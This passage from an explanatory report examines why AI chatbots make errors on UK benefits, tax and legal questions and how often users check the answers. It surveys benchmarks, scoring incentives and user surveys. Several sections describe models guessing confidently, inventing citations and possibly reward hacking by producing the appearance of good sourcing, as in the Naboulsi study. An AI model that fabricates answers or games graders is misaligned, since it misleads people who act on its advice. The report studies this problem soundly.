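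**"What does 'means-tested' mean for benefits in the UK?"** This is a low-risk question. It names the country and asks for a general explanation, which has changed little in years and appears on many websites. The answer doesn't need an exact figure or a list of conditions. In the 2026 Which? audit, the tools did best on questions like this, such as how equity release works. The most likely error is a small omission, such as saying that the benefit depends on income without mentioning savings. That could mislead someone with large savings, but it would be easy to correct.

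**"How much can my mum get towards a walk-in shower?"** This question sounds just as simple but is high-risk. The answer depends on where she lives, which the asker hasn't given. In England, the main help is a Disabled Facilities Grant from the council, while Wales has a different maximum and Scotland has a different system. The asker also assumes that she qualifies. The amount can depend on her income and savings, and the council has to agree that the work is necessary. She may lose the grant if she has the shower fitted before the council approves the application. Some councils also have extra funds, which a chatbot is less likely to have information about.

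A chatbot could give the correct maximum for England and still leave the family thousands of pounds short. A better question would be "My mum lives in Leeds and has trouble using her bath. Could she get help with the cost of a shower, and what must she do before the work starts?" This version gives the location, doesn't assume she is eligible, and asks about the condition that matters most. Other conditions still apply and the local funds are still not well known, so the family should also read the council's own page before hiring a plumber.

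### Have error rates fallen since 2024?

Models have improved a lot on general knowledge in just over a year. The figures below are for the leading model at the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and for two later Claude models. The September figures come from that older leaderboard. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

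| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Late 2026 (revised questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The revised set leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so Fable 5.2's result is better than it looks beside the earlier ones. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, the first two rows, right answers nearly doubled while wrong answers fell by only about a quarter. Much of the progress came from questions that Claude 4.1 Opus would have declined or partly answered. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

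Results for law and government go back further, but show less steady progress. Invented citations from ChatGPT models became much rarer up to 2024, but were more common again in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's average score on the British government questions in CitizenQuery-UK was only slightly higher than GPT-4o's. In *HalluHard*, the failure rate on legal questions without search fell from 46.9% for GPT-5 in thinking mode to 33.5% for GPT-5.2.

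Such comparisons depend heavily on settings. GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of its legal claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A company that published only the lowest rate would make its model look much more reliable than many users would find it. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave the highest score "at any effort" for each test. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the accompanying technical document didn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Artificial Analysis' figures are more useful for tracking progress because the company runs its own tests and lists each setting separately.

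Even a perfect score on *AA-Omniscience* wouldn't show that a model could handle most of the features in the table. Jackson and colleagues put all the necessary context into each question and gave it a single correct answer, so no question leaves out a country it depends on, and questions with a false premise would fit the format poorly. In the original set, fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first published in 2025, so the test barely measures how models handle recent changes to rules. The improvement in scores is mainly good news for people who want an exact fact or ask about something obscure.

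Questions with several conditions remained hard in 2026. In Saturn's September test, even the best model failed most of the hardest ones. Details attributed to a real source also remain a problem, at least for the low-cost models Demir tested. The free tools in the 2026 Which? audit did badly on best-buy lists and on questions that don't name the country, and that audit is the latest evidence on both.

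## Why does a chatbot invent an answer instead of saying it does not know?

A chatbot could avoid many fabrications by saying it doesn't know, but no model in the CitizenQuery-UK benchmark did so on more than 1.6% of questions. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the first stage of training makes some false answers unavoidable, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward models for guessing. Nature published a revised version of the paper in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

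### Facts that appear only once

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It gets very good at things that follow patterns, such as spelling and grammar, but birthdays don't follow one. If a woman's birthday appears in one obituary and nowhere else, the model may learn that a date belongs at that point in the sentence without retaining which date, so any other date would be just as plausible. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

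To make the argument precise, they compare writing an answer with the easier task of labelling a given answer as valid or false. In the labelling test, half the answers are valid and half are random errors. They prove that, for any model straight after pretraining:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − (valid answers ÷ possible false answers) − δ

Here δ measures one way the model's probabilities differ from the text it learned from, and pretraining tends to make δ small. The fraction is also small for a birthday, because there are 364 wrong dates. If the model has no information about a birthday, its labels are no better than chance, so half are wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100% when the model writes a date.

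The researchers estimate how common such gaps are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for questions or "I don't know" as an answer.

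This would help explain why models make more mistakes about obscure court cases than about prominent ones. It explains invented references less well. Published work is mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store references poorly compared with databases. The false citations in *Varghese*, which joined the names of real cases to the wrong page numbers, look like this kind of failure.

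### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and to remove falsehoods. They could teach it at this stage to say "I don't know", but the most prominent tests penalize that answer.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly stating the maximum amount of a grant. Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.2 marks on average, so the model should always guess to get the best score. If a wrong answer loses three marks, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2 marks, and the model should say "I don't know".

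| Marks lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess with a 20% chance of being right | How sure the model must be for a guess to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Any chance at all |
| 1 | −0.6 | More than 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | More than 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | More than 90% |

If a right answer gains one mark, a wrong answer loses L marks and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L).

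Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, marks replies to real users out of 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so a made-up answer could score higher than an admission of ignorance.

For the Nature version, the researchers compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question as written, then again with a note that only right answers would get credit, so the model should make its best guess.

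| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, the older o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini, but it would still rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only right answers.

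GPT-5-mini's abstentions were mostly well judged. When the researchers told it to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right. It was still too confident, though, because fewer than half of its answers to the plain questions were right.

Larger models had the same problem. In February 2026, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would mark each answer. When an error lost the equivalent of three or nine marks, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The questions came from SimpleQA, which is full of obscure ones, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, so these models would make fewer errors on most everyday questions.

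### Is the scoring really to blame?

These results show that common tests reward guessing. They don't show that the tests are the reason models guess, and there are other candidates.

One reason is that developers often train models on people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). That might help explain why ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the incorrect £25,000 ISA allowance.

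Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training after pretraining makes models more likely to invent sources. The experiment used 900 questions about American federal case law, science and medicine, and 12 versions of freely downloadable models, some only pretrained and some trained further. In the models trained further, asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. In the models that were only pretrained, the share fell from 9% to 1%, but these models rarely cited anything. This contrast appeared in all three subjects. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources led to fewer fabrications than asking for citations.

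Steven Schwartz made requests of this kind when he asked ChatGPT for case law "in support." The opposite instruction, that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, seems to help. When Naboulsi added it to the prompt, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 68% to 32%.

Naboulsi also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for sources that exist but are obscure, where bluffing would be rewarded most, but this didn't happen. The results are consistent with training that rewards the appearance of good sourcing, but the models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. Testing these explanations would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed. The models were also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

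Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more radical objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They deny that a model guesses, because they think it can only continue text and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact. On this view, changing how answers are marked would affect how often a model says "I don't know" but would not make it say so at the right times. They argue that only an external check can prevent fabrication. Their check, the "Licensing Oracle", compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any answer that doesn't match. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

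GPT-5-mini's results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. Most of the questions the model declined were ones it would have got wrong, which would be very unlikely if it had no usable signal of its own uncertainty. An external check is still a good idea wherever a complete list of true answers exists. Court citations are an obvious candidate, but a complete and current list of every council's hardship payments would be much harder to maintain.

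*The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible question. We can't conclude much about benefits advice from this, because the proof would still hold if a model failed only on questions that nobody asks.

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. Eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all without web search, had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

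Hu and colleagues think a common association can overwhelm the detail that decides the question. Their example is someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. In 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182. Something similar could explain why chatbots sometimes gave Investing Insiders American mortgage data when it asked for British figures, although nobody has tested that directly.

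The theory also leaves out several kinds of error that matter for law and benefits. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover mistakes that depend on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. A question that doesn't name the user's country has the same problem. The theory explains little about outdated answers or missing conditions, because each statement in such an answer may match something true in the training text. It therefore explains invented cases and wrong amounts better than it explains the omissions that made up more than half of the failures in Saturn's test.

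### What can still go wrong when a chatbot searches

Search should help most with facts that appear only once, because the software can fetch the council's page instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a benchmark that gives no marks for "I don't know" still favours an invented answer.

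Search can also find the wrong page. Many systems convert the question and every page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choose the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The first version of GOV.UK Chat worked like this. The 2025 and 2026 notices about the Boiler Upgrade Scheme would probably have very similar numbers, and so might English and Scottish guidance on the same subject. Unless the software also checks dates and places, it can easily pick the wrong page.

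The Which? audits found chatbots relying on several poor sources, including American websites, a Reddit thread and a sponsored link, but didn't measure how often this happens. The closest figure for how often chatbots use old information is Saturn's, at 1.3% of answers, but the models it tested may not have been searching the web.

Even when the software finds the right page, the model may not receive all of it. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers often divide long pages into pieces and retrieve only those that seem relevant. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that GOV.UK Chat sometimes couldn't answer because a page was too long, and that its developers were looking for a way to divide pages without losing important context. If the software retrieved only the first paragraph of North Lanarkshire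 Council's page on voter ID, for example, the model could give a wrong answer because it wouldn't receive the exception for Scottish Parliament elections.

The best measurements concern citations that don't support the claim. In *HalluHard*, search made faulty references much rarer, but the cited sources still didn't support about half of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions. Models would probably do better with ordinary web pages than with research papers, but the results suggest that search is much better at producing a real source than at making the answer agree with it. A user who opens a link and finds a genuine government page has ruled out a made-up source, which is the rarer problem, but still doesn't know whether the page supports the answer.

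### Do approved sources solve the problem?

Developers can avoid forums, adverts and foreign websites by limiting a chatbot to a collection of trusted documents. Companies that sell research tools to lawyers were early to try this. Magesh and colleagues tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found error rates of 17% to 33%, counting both false answers and citations that didn't support what the tool had written. Naboulsi finds these rates more troubling than the higher ones for chatbots without search, because these tools look up cases in a legal database before they answer.

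Those products have changed since, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later results for general-purpose models aren't obviously better. On *HalluHard*'s legal questions, about a third of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed even with web search on. An answer usually contains several claims, so a given failure rate is worse per claim than per answer. But these models were searching the open web, and the benchmark was designed to be hard.

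GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on guidance from the government's website, is the best-documented attempt to do this for benefits, tax and other public services. The figures below come from the Government Digital Service's two progress reports.

| | January 2024 report | March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | Claude (latest version) |
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 on the web, 641 in the app |
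| Accuracy | No figure, but below the standard for GOV.UK | 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test |
| Answers reviewed | A sample of unstated size | 1,084 from the web pilot, 1,338 from the app pilot |
| Suitable questions left unanswered | No figure | 12% |
| Satisfied users | Just under 65% | 64% of app users surveyed |

In the 2024 experiment, reviewers saw a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. By 2026, accuracy was much higher. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions that the chatbot answered, out of every 100 suitable questions it answered about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and did not answer 12.

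The marking was strict: an answer had to meet every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question. The Government Digital Service also reports that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants. It credits the improvement to both its own data scientists and better models, so we can't tell how much came from using official guidance. Satisfaction barely changed, although the 2026 figure appears to be based on 45 survey responses.

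A chatbot can give wrong answers even when it draws on official pages. New York's MyCity chatbot used them and still told businesses they could do things that were illegal.

### How much would honest models leave unanswered?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a version of GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions. Its error rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader of the technology forum Hacker News who objected that "Nobody would use something that did that".

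In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can decline only the questions they would get wrong. If models could, the objection would have little force. A model may judge its average accuracy well without being able to tell which answers are wrong. For example, if it is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, its confidence is correct on average but doesn't help it decide when to abstain.

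Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 75 out of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. Its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as those of some real models. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, leaving 36 of the 75. With confidence scores at the top of the range they found in earlier research, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

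The results from Kalai and colleagues are a little more encouraging. When GPT-5-mini answered the plain questions selectively instead of guessing at everything, it lost about a quarter of its right answers and avoided nearly three-quarters of its wrong ones. They also had each of the four larger models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Judging by the published scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and its right answers from 71% to 61%. That seems worthwhile for someone asking about a tax deadline, though about one in eight of the remaining answers was still wrong and the method more than doubles the model's work.

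How sure a chatbot should be before it answers depends on how much a mistake would cost the user. Suppose a correct answer about heat pump grants saves a homeowner £10 worth of time, and a wrong one loses them the £7,500 grant. The loss is 750 times the gain, so by the formula above the chatbot should answer only if it is about 99.9% sure. A chatbot that followed this rule would hardly ever discuss grants. But this threshold applies only if the homeowner acts on the answer without checking it. If they check the official page before signing anything, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time may be quite useful.

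Yona and colleagues prefer roughly this solution. They want models to give their best answer, worded with as much confidence as the model is likely to give the same answer again. A warning on every answer would not help, because it doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Their approach misses some errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. It also depends on people noticing hesitant wording and acting on it.

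For benefits questions, a chatbot can often answer the part it knows and say what it doesn't know. It could explain that a council must approve a disability grant before the work starts, then say that it doesn't have the local amount and link to the council's page. Malaysia's official chatbot did something similar when it referred Wong to the road transport department for the cost of a driving licence.

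### What AI companies have changed

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It also ranks stating uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that the company wants its models to use outside tools, ask for help or stop when they are unsure.

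Anthropic has changed how it reports some results. Its 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts one mark for each wrong answer, as *AA-Omniscience* also does. This is better than counting only right answers, but a model can still gain from guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, and few people would want to claim a benefit based on an answer that uncertain.

The newest models still differ greatly in how readily they abstain, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on *AA-Omniscience* shows. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the recent progress has come from models learning more facts, not from getting better at recognising what they don't know. The earlier *AA-Omniscience* results support this, since right answers rose much faster than wrong ones fell.

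Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a figure for how often its models ask which country a user lives in. The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after finding that it sometimes gave no answer because of how people phrased their questions. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have less reason to do this while they compete on standard benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks give no credit for a request for clarification, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a model that replied "Do you live in England or Scotland?" would get the same mark as one that invented a grant.

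## How often do people check what a chatbot tells them?

A made-up grant or an outdated tax rate does much less harm if the person who asked checks it before acting. Evidence on how often people check comes in three forms, which measure different things. Surveys record what people say they do. Conversation records show what people typed after an answer, but not what they did outside the chat. Researchers who watch people use a chatbot can count clicks, but usually for only a few people and on questions the researchers chose.

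### What people say they do

Most surveys of whether people check chatbot answers come from companies with something to sell. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 American and British consumers, more than 1,000 of whom used chatbots. F-Secure sells security products, and it asked people who avoid chatbots whether a security guarantee would change their minds. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* carries a press release from a company called Clear Spark Digital. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) describes a survey of American web users by the website Exploding Topics. The site's owner, Semrush, sells tools that track how often AI answers mention a business.

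Official statistics on how often people check chatbot answers don't seem to exist. The best academic figures are in the *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on a survey in six countries by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford.

| Survey | Who answered | Habit | Most careful group | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | US and UK chatbot users | Checking answers | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% |
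| National Law Review | US AI users | Verifying AI information | 17.4% always | About 12% |
| Reuters Institute | People who had seen an AI answer in a web search | Clicking its links | 33% always or often | 28% |
| Martin | US web users | Clicking links in Google's AI Overviews | 19% always or usually | More than 40% |

The share of people who rarely or never check runs from 12% to over 40%, and question wording probably explains a lot of the difference. Two of the surveys asked only about clicking links, which misses people who check an answer by looking up the rule in another tab. F-Secure describes its 35.5% in one place as people who rarely or never check answers, and in another as people who rarely or never check those that "sound confident". If respondents had confident answers in mind, they may check hesitant ones more often.

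F-Secure emphasises that 70.1% check only sometimes, rarely or never, although 89.5% think checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility. The same figures also show that 64.5% check at least sometimes.

F-Secure also found that only 30.9% of users said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it, which is hard to reconcile with these results. If 70.1% often skip the check, many of them must think they have never "relied" on an unchecked answer. Some may have forgotten, but people also ask chatbots many things out of curiosity and do nothing with the answers. A low rate of checking therefore doesn't mean an equally high rate of acting on unchecked information.

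In F-Secure's survey, 41.4% of people who used chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of people who used them only for certain tasks or simple ones. F-Secure points out that broad use might make people less careful, or that less careful people might use chatbots for more things.

When F-Secure's respondents did check, 76.8% searched online and 53.5% relied on their own knowledge. One in five asked the same chatbot again, which isn't an independent check. In the Clear Spark survey, 72% of AI users turned to Google to check answers. This is usually better than asking the chatbot again, but Google may put another AI-generated answer at the top of the page. The Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent reportedly found it in such an answer. People's own knowledge is a good check on a recipe but a poor one on a tax threshold they had to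 ask about.

### Acting on advice about money

Two surveys asked specifically about money. El Issa, in *Data*, reports on the Harris Poll that NerdWallet commissioned in June 2026. Financial companies pay NerdWallet to advertise on its site, and chatbots compete with its own guides for people's money questions. Of the 496 Americans who had asked a chatbot about personal finance, 27% had acted on its advice, which is about 134 people. The poll asked them what they did the most recent time:

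- 36% asked the chatbot follow-up questions.
- 29% did more research online.
- 20% acted right away.
- 9% talked to a financial adviser.
- 5% talked to someone else they trusted.

NerdWallet highlights the 20% who acted at once, but with so few respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 27%. The 36% who asked the chatbot follow-up questions may matter more. The percentages add up to 99, which suggests that each person gave one answer. If so, 56% consulted only the chatbot before they acted, and 43% went to another source. The 56% is probably a little too high, because some of those who asked follow-up questions may also have searched online and picked the option that described them best.

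The other survey comes from Evergreen.ai, an AI advice app owned by an investment adviser. Its founder, who is selling an alternative to existing chatbots, used the results to ask whether the ones people already use "were built to deserve their trust". Almazora (2026), in *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers*, reports that the survey covered 1,981 Americans aged 25 to 75 who make or share their household's financial decisions. Nearly half (48.4%) had asked a chatbot about their finances. Of these users, 77.8% had acted on its answers, and 28.7% had done so without checking.

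Based on those last two figures, about 37% of the people who acted did so without checking. This group was more careful than NerdWallet's, perhaps because everyone in it had some responsibility for a household's money. The wording of the questions may also explain the difference, since people may be more willing to say they "asked follow-up questions" than to admit they didn't check.

Surprisingly, 41.9% of chatbot users with a financial adviser had acted on an unchecked answer, compared with 14.4% of users without one. The study suggests that people used to taking advice may treat the chatbot as one more adviser. But people with advisers were much more likely to have asked a chatbot about money at all (63.8% against 38.5%). If they also asked more often, they had more chances to act on an unchecked answer. Because the survey counted people, not questions, it can't show whether they were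 less careful or just asked more often.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

The often-repeated claim that 92% of people don't check AI answers almost certainly comes from the Exploding Topics survey. *Fallacies* (2025), a blog post from that September, quotes a news headline reading "92 Percent of People Don't Check Their AI Answers, a New Report Warns". It also repeats several numbers from the article, including the 42.1% of users who had found inaccurate or misleading information in AI Overviews, and these match Martin's figures. The survey was out by July, when Dataconomy's *We use AI billions of times a day but* (2025) gave matching results from more than 1,100 Americans.

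The survey found that 7.71% of respondents "always" follow the links in Google's AI Overviews. The other 92% includes the 11% of all respondents who said they usually follow them and roughly 40% who must have said they sometimes do, because only a little over 40% answered "rarely" or "never".

By March 2026 the claim had become stronger. AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a page promoting an online quiz, cites an unnamed report for the claim that 92% of AI users "never fact-check the answers they receive". The original figure was for people who did not always click a link when using one Google feature, but the page presents it as the share of all AI users who never check answers by any method.

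About 92% of Americans in one survey didn't always open the sources of Google's AI summaries. This is unsurprising, since the summaries appear above searches for things like film times. No survey in the table shows that anywhere near 92% never check.

Even the figure of 8% for people who always click the links may be too high. Of the people who said they always did, 63% also said they always trusted the summaries, compared with 8.5% of respondents overall. People who always trusted the summaries were also twice as likely as the average respondent to worry "a lot" about AI's effect on the environment. Some respondents may have picked the strongest option whatever the question was, in which case fewer than 8% always click. That seems at least as likely as there being a group of users who always trust the summaries, always click the links and worry a lot about the environment.

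### What people type next

Conversation records avoid the problem of people overstating how careful they are. The largest study is *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026). It used conversations from before November 2025 in two public collections: ShareChat, which contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations collected. Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, producing 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

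A language model then sorted the users' messages. If a chatbot tells a Scottish homeowner that they can apply for the heat pump grant after installation, the reply "Where does it say that?" counts as checking. "Home Energy Scotland says I need a written offer first" counts as challenging, because it makes a competing claim. "Which documents do I need?" counts as accepting. The model set aside about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the reply didn't engage with it.

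Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. Evergreen.ai's figure is also 28.7%, but the match is a coincidence.

Biswas and Lin don't give the overall split between questioning and disputing, but they publish how often each follows another kind of message. For example, when a message accepted the previous answer, the next message questioned the new answer 8.2% of the time and disputed it 10.1% of the time. Combining these rates with the overall totals gives a rough estimate of 12% questioning and 17% disputing. This assumes that first replies follow the same pattern as later ones, which may be wrong.

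The split matters because in many of the questions, users asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. By this study's definition, Steven Schwartz was checking when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. Disputing an answer is often better evidence of outside knowledge, since the user must have a different answer in mind. They may have found it on an official page, remembered it or made it up, and the study didn't test whether they were right.

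### What the records miss

The records contain only messages, so a user who opens the mygov.scot page, sees that the chatbot was right and asks the next question can't be distinguished from one who believed the answer without checking. A user who finds that the chatbot was wrong might dispute the answer, but might just as well close the chat and follow the official page. The study then leaves out that answer, because there is no next message. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that their "accepting" group includes people who checked elsewhere. The 28.7% figure therefore doesn't show that people left the other 71.3% of answers unchecked.

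The figure could be too high as a guide to benefits or tax questions. Many conversations were about technical problems, where a user who runs code and gets an error message has an immediate reason to complain. Among conversations with at least five answers that could be checked, 14.0% of those about technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 12.4% of those about finding information and 5.2% of those about writing. People who share their conversations publicly may also not be typical, and some probably shared them because the chatbot had said something silly.

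The model's sorting is also imperfect. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. Some messages the model labelled as accepting may have been doubtful, which would make the true rate higher.

How often users question answers also varies widely between conversations, so the average may describe very few users. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70.6% of the answers. Users who disputed one answer disputed the next 34.6% of the time, mostly because some conversations were argumentative throughout. In an experiment on friendly chatbots, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly found that some people always fact-checked and others never did.

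Only 1.33% of the answers in these records that could be checked contained a web address for users to click on, whereas software flagged 31.9% for appeals to research, experts, reports or some other authority. The software was wrong about a third of the time in a small test. After correcting for that, answers with such appeals were still about 16 times as common as answers with a web address.

The 1.33% may understate how often users saw links, because the saved copies of ChatGPT and Gemini conversations omit the separate source lists that may have appeared on screen. Many of the conversations also predate the spread of web search in chatbots, and a chatbot with search switched on in late 2026 will usually show far more links. It would be unfair to blame users in the older conversations for not opening sources, since the chatbot probably hadn't offered any.

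After allowing for topic, platform and length, people were more likely to question or dispute an answer if it contained a web address. The ratio of questioning to accepting was about 1.7 times as high as for answers without one, and the ratio of disputing to accepting was about 1.9 times as high. People may have opened the page and found that it said something else, or chatbots may have given links mostly on subjects where people were already inclined to argue. The records don't include clicks, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

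### Who opens the links?

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, tracked how 12 undergraduates used the references in chatbot answers. The students put questions to nine systems, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Perplexity, and judged whether each answer was accurate. Nobody told them to look at the references. The software logged when they clicked on a reference or moved the mouse over one, which often brings up a preview.

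Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when Ouyang and Narechania had rated that system's references as poor.

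This is striking because judging accuracy was the students' whole task. But it is unclear whether the 12% is a share of the references or of the answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in a separate part of the study, so if the students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable way to check. If they instead clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they opened none in about seven answers out of eight, which would be careless.

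Twelve students can't represent the public, and they had little reason to care about the answers. One question was why leaves change colour in autumn. A student might already know the answer without opening a source, and would lose nothing by getting it wrong. The students could also have checked answers by searching elsewhere, which a count of clicks on references wouldn't include.

Surveys consistently find that most people don't routinely click the links in chatbot answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a UK Ipsos survey said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study for AOP, a publishers' body whose members lose visitors when people stay in the chatbot.

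The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on how people use chatbots for news found a much lower figure. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news. If a fifth of respondents had used one, for instance, 4% of all respondents would be 20% of users, close to the AOP figure.

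In the same survey, 44% of chatbot users who do go to the source said they wanted to verify facts, and 43% said they wanted to check the source. Both reasons were more common than among people who click from search engines or social media. A click from a chatbot seems to be a better sign of checking than a click from search results, where people have to open a page to read it.

Larger experiments have tested whether people reject a bad answer, not whether they look it up. Tangermann's *Just Giving Up* describes a series by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania. Across more than 9,500 trials with 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. In principle, people can spot faulty reasoning by thinking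 harder, but they can't work out this year's ISA limit or the deadline for an unfair dismissal claim that way, so these results are weak evidence of how often people would look up a rule.

### Does "rarely check" hold for law, money and benefits?

It is fair to say that people rarely open the sources a chatbot cites, at least routinely. The student experiment is weak evidence by itself, but in every survey that asked about clicking on sources, most people also said they don't usually do it. People question answers more often. They did so more than a quarter of the time in the conversation records, which miss everyone who checked somewhere else. Comparing an answer with an independent source matters most, but the only evidence of how often people do this is their own accounts. About two-thirds of F-Secure's respondents said they do it at least sometimes, although some of them meant asking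 the chatbot again.

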